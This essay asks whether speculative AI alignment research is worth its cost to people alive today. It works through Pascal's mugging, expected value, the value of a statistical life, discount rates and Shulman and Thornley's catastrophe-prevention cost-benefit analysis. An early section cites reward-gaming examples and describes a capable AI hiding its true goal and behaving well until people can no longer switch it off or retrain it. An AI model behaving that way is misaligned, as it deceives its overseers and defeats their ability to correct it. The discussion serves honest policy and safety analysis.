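# Is speculative AI alignment research worth its cost to people alive today?

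## The question and the ideas it needs

AI alignment research is work on getting artificial intelligence systems, including ones far more capable than people, to do what people intend. Suppose a small group of researchers asks a foundation for 10 million dollars to pursue one idea in this field, and says openly that the idea will probably fail. The mathematics may not work out, or it may work out but be useless for the systems that companies build. If the idea succeeds, it might help prevent a catastrophe in which an AI system that nobody can control kills most or all of the people alive. The same money would almost certainly save lives if given to a good health charity.

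Some people react to this by saying that, with everyone's life at stake, even a slim chance of helping is worth 10 million dollars. Others think the foundation is falling for Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a short dialogue, in which a mugger with no weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him, by magic, with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the odds of this at one in 10 quadrillion, works out that he is trading one happy day for an expected hundred, and hands the wallet over. Most readers feel that Pascal has made a mistake, but it's hard to say where, because the mugger can offset any amount of doubt by raising his offer.

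Both reactions appeared in a 2015 dispute. The journalist Dylan Matthews had attended a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good), where attendees told him that reducing AI risk was enormously important however small the chance of success. He called this Pascal's mugging, and doubted that anyone could tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. A reply, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, argued that being deeply unsure of a probability is no reason to think it tiny. It quoted Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who put a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and said he had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering out of hand for that reason. One commenter, unconvinced by the reply, took Matthews to mean that nobody has evidence for one tiny number over another,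 so the enthusiasts have no lower limit on the odds.

The commenter had a point about evidence. To judge the project, we need to estimate how likely it is to help and how much is at stake if it does. Someone who puts the likelihood at 1 in 100,000 and someone who puts it at 10⁻¹⁵ differ by a factor of ten billion, so they could reach very different conclusions about whether the project is worthwhile.

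### Alignment research and its long shots

The need for alignment research arises from how developers train AI systems. They score a system's outputs with a reward function and adjust the system to score higher, but the score is a stand-in for what they want. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, collect cases where systems did something other than what their developers wanted. One system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another trained on a video game in which the player wins by touching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system still headed to the far right. It could still play well, but it had learned the wrong goal. Mistakes like these do little harm while people can switch the system off or retrain it. The worry is that a sufficiently capable system would realize people would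 do so if they noticed its real goal, and would behave well until they no longer could.

A lot of alignment work isn't speculative, at least as a way of improving current models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, estimated that more than 500 people work on steering existing models towards better behaviour, mostly in AI companies' training teams. They can see fairly soon whether the next model behaves better.

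An alignment agenda is a research programme to make advanced AI do what people intend, and it is speculative if its own supporters or critics expect it will probably fail. Three programmes in the survey might qualify. Researchers on "heuristic explanations" want formal accounts of how a neural network produces its behaviour, good enough to predict when an unfamiliar input will trigger extreme behaviour. Agent foundations is philosophical and mathematical work on concepts such as agency, decision and abstraction, which might one day be useful to a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda hope for a mathematical theory of agents, human and artificial, that specifies what it would mean for two of them to be aligned.

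None of these has agreed odds of success. The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on formal explanations, and its executive director, on returning to the job, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the agenda was "an ambitious bet" and that its chances were exciting. Someone could say this whether they expected the agenda to work or to fail. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the agenda also changed so much in about 15 months that earlier public descriptions leave out a lot of what the centre now considers central, so an outsider's estimate of its prospects could go out of date quickly.

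### Expected value, and what a project changes

The usual way to weigh a long shot is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a charity can either save 5 people for certain or take a 1-in-100 chance of saving 1,000. The gamble has an expected value of 10 lives (1,000 × 0.01), so by this measure it is twice as good, even though it has a 99-in-100 chance of saving nobody. The foundation's choice is the same kind of choice with bigger numbers. With about 8 billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives in expectation.

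The probability in that last sum is the absolute risk reduction, the amount by which the project lowers the probability of catastrophe. It is easy to confuse with the probability of catastrophe itself, which is the subject of most public argument. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, whose estimate Shulman and Thornley use, gives a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century. Spending 10 million dollars on the project may reduce that 10% by only a very small amount.

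In an invented example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and the project has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a method that works. A working method would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, since it may arrive too late or the company that needs it may never use it. The project would then lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. So someone can think an AI catastrophe is quite likely and still think this particular project is close to worthless.

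Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, somewhat glossed over the distinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He divided what society spends each year to avoid a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the yearly probability implied by that spending. If the true probability is much higher, he reasoned, society should spend more. In his asteroid example, spending about $4 million a year to avoid a $3 quadrillion loss from a two-kilometre asteroid implies a yearly chance of around 1 in 800 million, but the real chance is nearer 1 in 250,000.

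In *The Big One* (2007), a review of the book, Parson explained that this calculation ignores how much the spending reduces the risk. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however serious the risk. If a cheap measure would eliminate it, the right amount may be far below the expected loss. Suppose instead that each 1% increase in spending cuts the probability by *a*%. The best level of spending is then *a* times the expected loss that remains, so if *a* is 0.1, society should spend a tenth of what Posner's rule suggests. Parson still found the conclusion about asteroids persuasive. People who disagree about a speculative alignment agenda mostly disagree about how much spending on it would change the risk.

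### The size of the prize

Besides the chance of success, we need to estimate what success would be worth. The estimate varies enormously depending on whether we count people who don't exist yet.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) collects arguments from its supporters and critics. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill sets out their stronger claim that effects on the far future matter more than anything else about what we do now. Their argument depends on how many people could live in the future. If there is even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future lives is 100 trillion. The number is higher if we include the possibility of space settlement or digital minds, and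 Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

Even a small chance of saving 10²⁴ future lives has a huge expected value. A 1-in-100,000 chance is worth 10¹⁹ lives in expectation. Thornley describes a case very like the foundation's, in which spending $1 billion on alignment gives a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The case invites the charge of fanaticism, which Thornley reports that Greaves and MacAskill regard as one of the most pressing objections to their view.

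Many people reject an earlier step, the idea that a life which never begins is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the intuition to Derek Parfit's phrase "what is bad must be bad for someone" and to Jan Narveson, who held that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Human extinction is still a horror on this view because it kills everyone, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

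The view has a well-known difficulty. Suppose one generation uses up the world's resources, and people two centuries later have worse lives as a result. Conserving those resources would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those later people would never have been born. Depletion therefore made none of them worse off, provided their lives are worth living, yet it still seems wrong. Some philosophers respond by adding up everyone's wellbeing, but they then have to prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, thriving one. Philosophers have not settled how to resolve these problems.

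Person-affecting views also differ in whom they count. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, separates views that count only people who exist now from views that also count people who will exist anyway. A bomb set to explode in a thousand years harms nobody on the narrower view and a great many people on the wider one. This report uses the narrower view and counts only people alive today. That choice matters for slow research. Lewis notes that protection arriving ten years from now is worth less on this view, because some of today's people will have died by then and those who replaced them count for little.

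### Why count only the living

A funder can use this restriction without believing in it. Shulman and Thornley object to resting public policy on the longtermist argument because many people do not accept its premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Leave the premise out, and people who disagree about population ethics can at least argue over the same sum. For anyone who does care about future generations, and expects their lives to be good on the whole, the sum is a floor: whatever the project is worth to the living, it is worth more than that in total. (Someone who expects the long-run future to be bad can't read it that way.)

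Counting only people alive today also limits how much good a project can do. The mugger's argument works because he can always promise a larger reward, and he doesn't need magic to do it. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. With a limit of 8 billion people, he can't keep raising the reward, and any project with less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of saving everyone saves less than one life in expectation.

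An asteroid estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use shows how much difference the cap makes. Spending 1.2 billion dollars to find every remaining asteroid wider than 10 kilometres would lower the chance of extinction over the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion. This would save about 300,000 lives for every 100 dollars if we count 10²⁴ future lives, but only about 0.03 of a life for the entire 1.2 billion dollars if we count only people alive today.

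Giving future people a little weight doesn't limit the possible benefit the way counting only people alive today does. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that if each of a dozen future generations counts for even a tenth as much as the present one, together they outweigh everyone alive, and there may be far more than a dozen. Counting only people alive today limits the number of people who could benefit, but it limits the total benefit only if there is some bound on how much each person could gain. If advanced AI might give them extremely long and happy lives, that limit is higher.

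Posner was early to apply cost-benefit analysis to human extinction, but he did not count only the living. He doubled the death toll of an extinction-level asteroid strike to allow for future lives not lived. In 2015 Baum argued that the case for preventing catastrophes need not appeal to the far future. By then Wiblin was already defending work on such risks by comparing its odds of success to those of ordinary political campaigning. Lewis roughly estimated the value of reducing extinction risk if only existing people matter, and knew of no earlier attempt to put numbers on it. Shulman and Thornley rebuilt the argument with the methods that US agencies use for safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones used an economic model to ask how much spending would be justified if future generations were given no value.

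Applying all this to the foundation's 10 million dollars takes several steps. The first is to put a money value on small cuts in people's risk of death, as governments already do. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures, and then the economic models, show what happens when analysts apply such values to catastrophe. A single research agenda is much smaller than a national programme, so the next step is to estimate how much risk it could remove, and then the lowest chance of success at which it would be worth its cost. Even a project that passes a government's test might do less good than a health charity, so it also has to be compared with other ways of saving lives. People alive today also stand to gain from advanced AI, which affects how much they would lose from a catastrophe or a delay. The last step is to use these figures to judge whether the objection about tiny chances of huge payoffs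 still applies when only living people count.

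## Putting a money value on the lives of people alive today

Suppose a town of 10,000 people can buy a water filter that would cut each resident's chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Nobody can tell in advance whose life it would save. The town asks each resident the most they would pay for it, and the average answer is $1,420. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing the average payment by the cut in risk (1,420 ÷ 0.0001) gives the same number.

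Each resident has said what a small cut in risk is worth to them, much as people do when they pay extra for a car with better brakes. None of them has put a price on a life. If the residents' risks are independent, the filter has about a 37% chance of preventing no deaths this year and about a 26% chance of preventing two or more.

Agencies can't poll everyone about every new rule, so they use research on how people trade money against risk. Some researchers use stated-preference surveys, in which they describe a risk and a product or programme that would reduce it, and ask people what they would pay. They can ask about any risk, including ones that nobody can currently buy protection against. But respondents don't actually pay, and most people have little feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

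Other researchers look at what people do, most often at work. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays 1,000 dollars more, workers who take the riskier job accept 1,000 dollars for the extra risk, which implies a VSL of 10 million dollars. In practice, dangerous work may also be dirty or noisy, so researchers compare wages across many occupations and use statistics to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else. They must also assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

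*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) reports estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) between 3 and 10 times lifetime income or consumption, with an average of about 7. Americans consumed about $41,000 per person in 2017, or roughly $1.6 million over a lifetime, so the average estimate comes to about $11.2 million. One study the paper lists used airbag rules and used-car prices and found a VSL of $9 to $11 million. Another looked at soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist for a bonus and found only $3 to $4 million, possibly because people who join the army mind danger less than most.

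The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, $10.9 million for 2019 and $13.7 million for 2024. The department has kept the same method since 2013 and adjusts the result for inflation and growth in real incomes, so the rise doesn't mean that Americans have become more cautious.

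Other governments use very different numbers. British transport planners value each death prevented at roughly 2 million pounds, a figure originally based on surveys rather than wages. That is about a fifth of the American value, so a road scheme that would be worth building in the United States could be rejected in Britain as a waste of money, even if it saved the same number of people.

### Lives saved later

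If an alignment agenda succeeds, it will prevent deaths some years from now, and governments give less weight to later benefits. Analysts divide a benefit that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the annual discount rate. A benefit of $1 billion in lives saved 30 years from now is worth $552 million today at a rate of 2%, $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%.

American agencies again use discount rates of 3% and 7%. Both come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the instructions on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules. The 3% rate applies to effects on consumption and the 7% rate to effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2% in 2023, and President Trump's Executive Order 14192 reversed this, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications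 for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025, less than a year after agencies had begun to apply it to proposed rules.

The Office of Management and Budget also updates another set of rates every year, which is easy to confuse with these. The other set is for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building and does not apply to regulations. *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) gives the latest ones.

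Discounting reduces the value of future lives a little less than it appears to, because the VSL rises as people get richer. If the VSL grows by 1% a year on top of inflation, a 3% discount rate reduces the value of preventing a future death by only about 2% a year. At a 7% rate, even with that growth, a ten-year wait removes 44% of the value. The choice of rate could therefore easily decide whether slow theoretical research passes a cost-benefit test, even among people who agree about everything else.

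### Years of life, and whose years

The VSL is the same for a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old, though saving the younger one gains many more years of life. The alternative is to value each year of life, and the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also accounts for health. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year half as good counts as 0.5, so a treatment that gives someone ten more years at 0.7 adds 7 QALYs.

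Putting a price on a year of life is at least as hard as putting one on a small risk of death. Health systems do it when they decide which treatments to fund, and England's for many years used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law article about whether a court should stop a particle collider that might destroy the Earth, uses $129,000 a year, a figure from a study of kidney dialysis. An analyst can also divide the VSL by the number of years an average person has left. A VSL of $14.2 million divided by 40 years is $355,000 a year. The English threshold is much lower partly because it reflects what a health service with a fixed budget can afford.

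Age now makes a large difference. At 355,000 dollars a year, preventing the death of someone with 60 years left is worth 21.3 million dollars, compared with 5.3 million for someone with 15 years left. If the analyst discounts later years at 3% and keeps the value for the average person at 14.2 million, the two values move closer together, to about 17 million and 7.3 million.

If a catastrophe kills everyone, valuing all lives equally gives about the same total as valuing the years each person has left, as long as the price of a year is based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) for an average person. This is because the victims are of every age. The choice of method matters more when we compare such a catastrophe with a danger that mostly kills old people or children. It also matters if the catastrophe is decades away, because people alive today will have fewer years left to lose by then.

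American agencies have mostly avoided adjusting the VSL for age, and the attempts have gone badly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis and dropped the idea after an outcry. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates products such as toys and furniture, instead doubled the VSL for children, to $26 million. In its notice, the commission pointed out that budget-office guidance at the time was for agencies to consider using the value of life-years as well as the VSL (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2024).

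In February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission reversed itself and returned to a single value for all ages. Its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) says that the doubled value for children rested on only four surveys, whose respondents included parents in Milan and Orlando, and which asked about cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning rather than dangerous products. Some of the differences between adults and children were not statistically significant. The rule also meant that a person's value halved on their 18th birthday. The commission worried that courts would strike down rules built on the figure, and that it would seem to be inflating benefits to get the regulations it wanted.

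These are good reasons to distrust that multiplier, but weaker reasons to think that age makes no difference. Thin evidence for doubling the value doesn't show that it should be the same at every age, and a value based on remaining years would fall gradually with age instead of changing suddenly at 18. The commission still uses a VSL and adjusts it for inflation.

### The EPA's change of practice

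A month earlier, in January 2026, the EPA made a decision that looks like a more basic challenge. In a rule on turbine emissions, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The *New York Times* said in a headline that the EPA now valued a human life at zero dollars. The agency had earlier estimated that cleaning up fine particles saved more than 230,000 lives a year.

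The EPA actually said it would go on considering health effects but would not price them while it reconsidered its methods, according to an NPR story carried by the Boston public broadcaster GBH. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that the EPA thought its dollar figures had given the public a false sense of precision. The agency would still estimate the tons of pollution a rule prevents. The advisory also notes that the Clean Air Act mostly doesn't let the EPA set standards by weighing costs against the money value of better health. The requirement to compare the two comes from presidential orders, which courts do not enforce.

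Still, the change could affect what gets regulated. The law professor Richard Revesz told NPR that the EPA continues to count industry's costs in dollars, so benefits without a dollar figure become easier to ignore. If the estimates are uncertain, the agency could have published a wide range, which would have been more informative than giving no figure.

The EPA's stated objection was that its estimates of benefits were uncertain. It did not argue that people place no value on small cuts in their risk of death, or that another method measures this value better. The US Department of Transportation's current guidance took effect in March 2026, after both changes. The EPA's objection would be stronger against alignment research, because decades of studies connect air pollution to deaths and no comparable evidence exists for a research agenda.

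### When the risk falls on everyone

About 340 million people live in the United States. At 14.2 million dollars each, their lives are worth roughly 4.8 quadrillion dollars, or about 160 times what the country produces in a year. Americans couldn't pay anything near this amount to prevent their extinction. Martin and Pindyck point out more generally that the value of a statistical life, applied to a whole population, can easily add up to more than the present value of 40 years of national income.

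The sum fails because the VSL applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who would pay 1,420 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death might pay close to 14,200 dollars to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance. At the same rate, they would have to pay 142,000 dollars to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, which many people could not raise, and 14.2 million dollars to avoid certain death, which hardly anyone could raise.

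Economists have tried to estimate what people would pay to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck write that it might be much more than the VSL, but the one estimate they cite is much lower. Hugonnier and colleagues, using the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people, found a VSL of $8.4 million and a "gunpoint" value of $447,000. The gunpoint value is lower because people can't pay more than they have, not because they care less about certain death. Most people would refuse any amount of money in return for being shot.

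The standard formula for the VSL shows what else it depends on:

VSL = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*) + *p* × *v*′(*w*)]

Here *w* is a person's wealth and *p* is their chance of dying. The numerator is how much better it is for them to be alive with that wealth, *u*(*w*), than to be dead and leave it to others, *v*(*w*). The denominator is how much good one more dollar would do them on average, allowing for the chance that they die and someone else gets it. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the loss from dying in dollars.

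The VSL rises with the chance of death, because money is less useful to someone who is less likely to live to spend it. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. It is small for ordinary risks, but people who fear AI often think the danger is not small. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%, the same as Ord's estimate for the loss of humanity's potential. Nobody would be left to inherit, so *v*′ is zero, and the formula gives a VSL about 11% higher than with no risk, which is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

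Limited wealth is also not much of an obstacle to valuing a project that reduces the risk only slightly. At the official rate, a one-in-a-million cut in everyone's risk is worth 14.20 dollars to each American, which people can afford. The total is about 4.8 billion dollars. Martin and Pindyck defend their own use of the VSL for pandemics on similar grounds, since even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. It is therefore safe to multiply the 4.8 quadrillion dollar figure by a tiny change in risk, but it would be absurd to treat it as what Americans would pay to remove the risk altogether. Removing a 10% risk would come to 1.42 million dollars per person, well outside the range the wage studies cover.

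Differences in wealth make lives harder to value once we count people outside rich countries. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by only 0.5 to 0.6%. On those estimates, the VSL in a country with a tenth of American income would be about 3.6 to 4.5 million dollars, compared with 1.42 million if it rose in proportion to income. A national government can avoid the problem by counting only its own citizens. A foundation that wants to save people anywhere has to decide whether a life in Malawi counts for less because people there have less money to spend on safety, and most such foundations would say that it doesn't.

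People might also regard a million deaths together as worse than a million deaths apart. Wage studies can't settle this, because a worker who dies in an accident leaves behind a family, an employer and a country that carry on much as before. We can't infer from the pay for dangerous work what people would give to prevent the loss of all of these at once. Parents might pay a lot more for a measure that also protects their children. But if we add the parents' payments for the children to a full VSL for each child, we may count some of the benefit twice.

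Martin and Pindyck leave this worry out of their model and count each death the same, however many people die. They use the VSL to convert deaths into lost consumption. With a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and a moderate aversion to risk, one death is as bad as a living person losing 88% of their consumption. A pandemic that kills 5% of the population, roughly as deadly as the 1918 flu, is as bad as everyone losing 26% of their consumption, and one that kills 10% is as bad as everyone losing 41%. They conclude that society should be willing to permanently give up more than 10% of its consumption to be rid of pandemics.

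Under the same formula, everyone dying is as bad as everyone losing 88% of their consumption, which is a huge but finite loss. This number is unreliable because Martin and Pindyck built the model for disasters in which survivors go on consuming as before and someone inherits the property of the dead. Neither condition holds if no one survives.

### Paying to avert several catastrophes

AI is one possible catastrophe among others, and money that people spend on averting one is not available for averting the rest. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) illustrates this with two disasters, each of which would halve consumption and is certain to happen at some future date unless someone prevents it. If only one existed, people would give up 33% of their consumption, now and at the later date, to avert it. If both existed, they would give up 40% to avert just one, because the other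 would leave them poorer and make each remaining dollar matter more. They would give up 60% to avert both, rather than the 80% we get by adding the amounts for each.

Averting two disasters can fail a cost-benefit test even when averting either one alone would pass. Suppose averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption, and people would pay up to 40% to avert either one alone. Once they have averted one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what they have left but still costs 35%, so they do best by averting exactly one.

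The paper also tries the method on seven real threats, including an engineered or natural virus, nuclear terrorism and floods, using numbers that the authors call speculative. The amounts people would pay to avert each threat separately add up to about 46% of consumption, but they would pay only 34% to avert all seven together. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert five of the threats and leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With higher risk aversion, it should avert four, including climate catastrophe, and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. In both cases, the benefit of averting any one of the seven threats on its own exceeds the cost.

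A foundation with 10 million dollars to spend can still use the usual cost-benefit test. Martin and Pindyck agree that it works for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. They also find that people would pay more than half as much to halve a risk as to remove it, so the first reductions are worth relatively more. But anyone proposing to spend several per cent of national income on AI safety can't add the benefits to those of equally large programmes on pandemics and climate without allowing for the overlap.

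### Whether tiny risks deserve a lower value

Everything so far assumes that the VSL stays the same as risks get very small. Posner, the judge who applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction, thought it might not. He accepted the usual figure of a few million dollars for ordinary risks, but used one a hundred times lower, about 50,000 dollars, for risks below one in a million. If he was right, a slightly smaller reduction in risk than the one in the earlier example would be worth about 14 cents instead of 14.20 dollars, and many long shots would look much worse.

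Posner offered three reasons to think the VSL is lower for tiny risks, and Parson found none of them convincing. Posner noted that the studies behind the VSL don't cover such small risks, but this gives no reason to think the value is lower there. He also argued that people ignore small risks. Parson replied that they often do, but that they exaggerate risks that are unfamiliar, dreaded or out of their control. An AI catastrophe is surely all three. Finally, Posner observed that people demand disproportionately large sums to accept large risks, and guessed that they demand disproportionately small sums to accept tiny ones. But standard theory already explains the pattern for large risks, and it implies a constant VSL for all risks below about 1 in 1,000.

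Posner's rule also has the strange result that an asteroid killing a quarter of humanity is five times as bad as one killing everyone. He valued each life at 2 million dollars for an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, because the yearly chance of that is above one in a million. For a larger and rarer asteroid that would kill everyone, he used 50,000 dollars. The first disaster therefore costs 3 quadrillion dollars and the second 600 trillion, even though he doubled the deaths in the second to allow for future generations.

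Johnson objected that "dead is dead." Someone who eats a peach carrying a lethal strain of E. coli is no less dead because the odds of contamination were one in a billion rather than one in three. He argued that people who pay disproportionately little to avoid tiny risks are being irrational, and that cost-benefit analysis is meant to protect decisions from that sort of mistake. He put the value of a life back to $5 million, which made the extinction of the 6 billion people then alive a loss of $30 quadrillion.

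Johnson was right to restore the higher value, but his argument is too broad. It would also rule out the way the rate changes for large risks, which is rational because people have limited money. A better objection is that Posner's discount depends on whether research projects are assessed together or separately. Suppose a hundred projects each lower the risk by 1 in 10 million. Together they lower it by 1 in 100,000, which is large enough for each life to count at full value. Assessed separately, each project is credited with only a hundredth of that value per life, so the same research is valued at a hundredth as much in total.

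Johnson concluded that cost-benefit analysis sheds little light on the end of the world, and he did not think that settling on a value for a life would change this. Posner had estimated that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would bring $2.1 billion in benefits and cost $1.7 billion. He put the expected loss from the chance of destroying the Earth at $500 million, which left the collider $100 million short. Johnson raised the benefits a little and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, figures he thought no less reasonable than Posner's guesses, and the collider came out $1.1 billion ahead. At $5 million a life, the expected loss alone is about $30 billion before discounting. Johnson then counted everyone who might live in the next five billion years, which raised the loss to nearly $4 × 10²⁴. He also noted that American tort law gives a dead person's estate nothing for the death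 itself.

Counting only people alive today removes the largest of these variations, and using a conventional VSL removes the hundredfold dispute with Posner. The estimate still depends on the probability of disaster. For the collider, Parson reports upper limits on the yearly probability that range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. Those limits differ by a factor of ten million, far more than the American and British values of a life do.

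## Shulman and Thornley's analysis of a catastrophe-prevention package

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should spend up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They have no good way to settle the probabilities of these disasters, the same problem that made estimates for the collider vary so much. They therefore choose unfavourable values for almost everything else and check whether the spending still pays for itself. The figures below come from the 2025 revision of their paper, whose main results barely changed from the first version, posted in 2023.

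### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates mostly from Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe this century, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

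The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine. If everyone's risk is equal, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, after allowing for people who will die of something else first.

Shulman and Thornley then assume that their package would lower the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

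| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the cut came this year | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

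The last step is needed because a catastrophe in 2035 would also kill children born after 2025. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to people already alive in 2025. That share would be higher if Shulman and Thornley counted lives instead of years, since the youngest children have the most years ahead of them. The benefit to living Americans still exceeds the cost by 29%.

Most of the other inputs also make the package look worse than it probably is. The $7 million figure is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which had a central value of $11.8 million. The 7% discount rate is the higher of the two standard rates. The calculation assumes that the government pays the full cost on the first day and that the risk falls only at the end of the decade. It also leaves out smaller catastrophes and all non-Americans, although cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage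 points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation.

The result is far more favourable with the numbers Shulman and Thornley think more reasonable: a 0.5-point cut in risk, the central $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. The benefit is then about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Counting 80% of that as the benefit to living Americans still gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 16.

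Shulman and Thornley also value the package by years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per QALY, a 0.1-point cut ten years from now is worth $412 billion, just above the package's $400 billion cost. But this includes the benefit to people born in the meantime. If living Americans get about 80% of it, they gain roughly $330 billion, which is less than the package costs. That is still slightly more than the itemised cost of $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley rounded up to $400 billion. So on the cautious figures, whether the package is worth its cost to people alive today depends on how we value their lives.

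### Which inputs are guesses

The value of a statistical life, the discount rates and the population figures come from government agencies and demographers. Most of the cost has a published source too. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats, and Shulman and Thornley double this to cover ten years. A proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor rivers and wastewater for new pathogens, would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention adds less than $1 billion. For reducing the risks from nuclear war and AI, they assume a cost of up to $10 billion each.

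The published risk estimates are the judgement of one philosopher, Toby Ord, and other estimates differ. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or leaves humanity permanently and severely disempowered. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2021 report, put the existential risk from AI above 10% by 2070 alone. Ord's 10% covers any outcome that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including some in which people survive but lose control of the future. The calculation treats all of these outcomes as killing at least 5 billion people.

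Spreading the risk evenly over the century is also questionable. Shulman and Thornley mention that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away, in which case the risk this decade is below 1.85%. But since Ord published his estimate in 2020, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so this decade may carry more than an even share of the century's risk.

These doubts matter less than they might seem to, because the 1.85% doesn't appear in the table. The size of the risk only limits how much the package can reduce it, so if the true risk were half as large and the package still cut it by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be the same.

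The result therefore depends heavily on the 0.1 points, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. To support it, they imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in whatever we are unsure about, in proportion to the evidence. If there is a 55% chance that the next president will be a Democrat, then 55% of the worlds elect one. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of these worlds, which they consider a modest claim.

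The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. By Shulman and Thornley's estimate, 18 or 19 of 1,000 such worlds would have a catastrophe this decade, and the package would have to save one of them for the claim to hold. This seems plausible for a programme that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms-control diplomacy and AI research. Their preferred figure, a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, would mean saving five of the 18 or 19, which is harder to accept without an explanation of which measures would achieve this.

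The cautious figures leave little room for error. If the actual reduction in risk is below about 0.077 percentage points, the benefit to living Americans is less than $400 billion.

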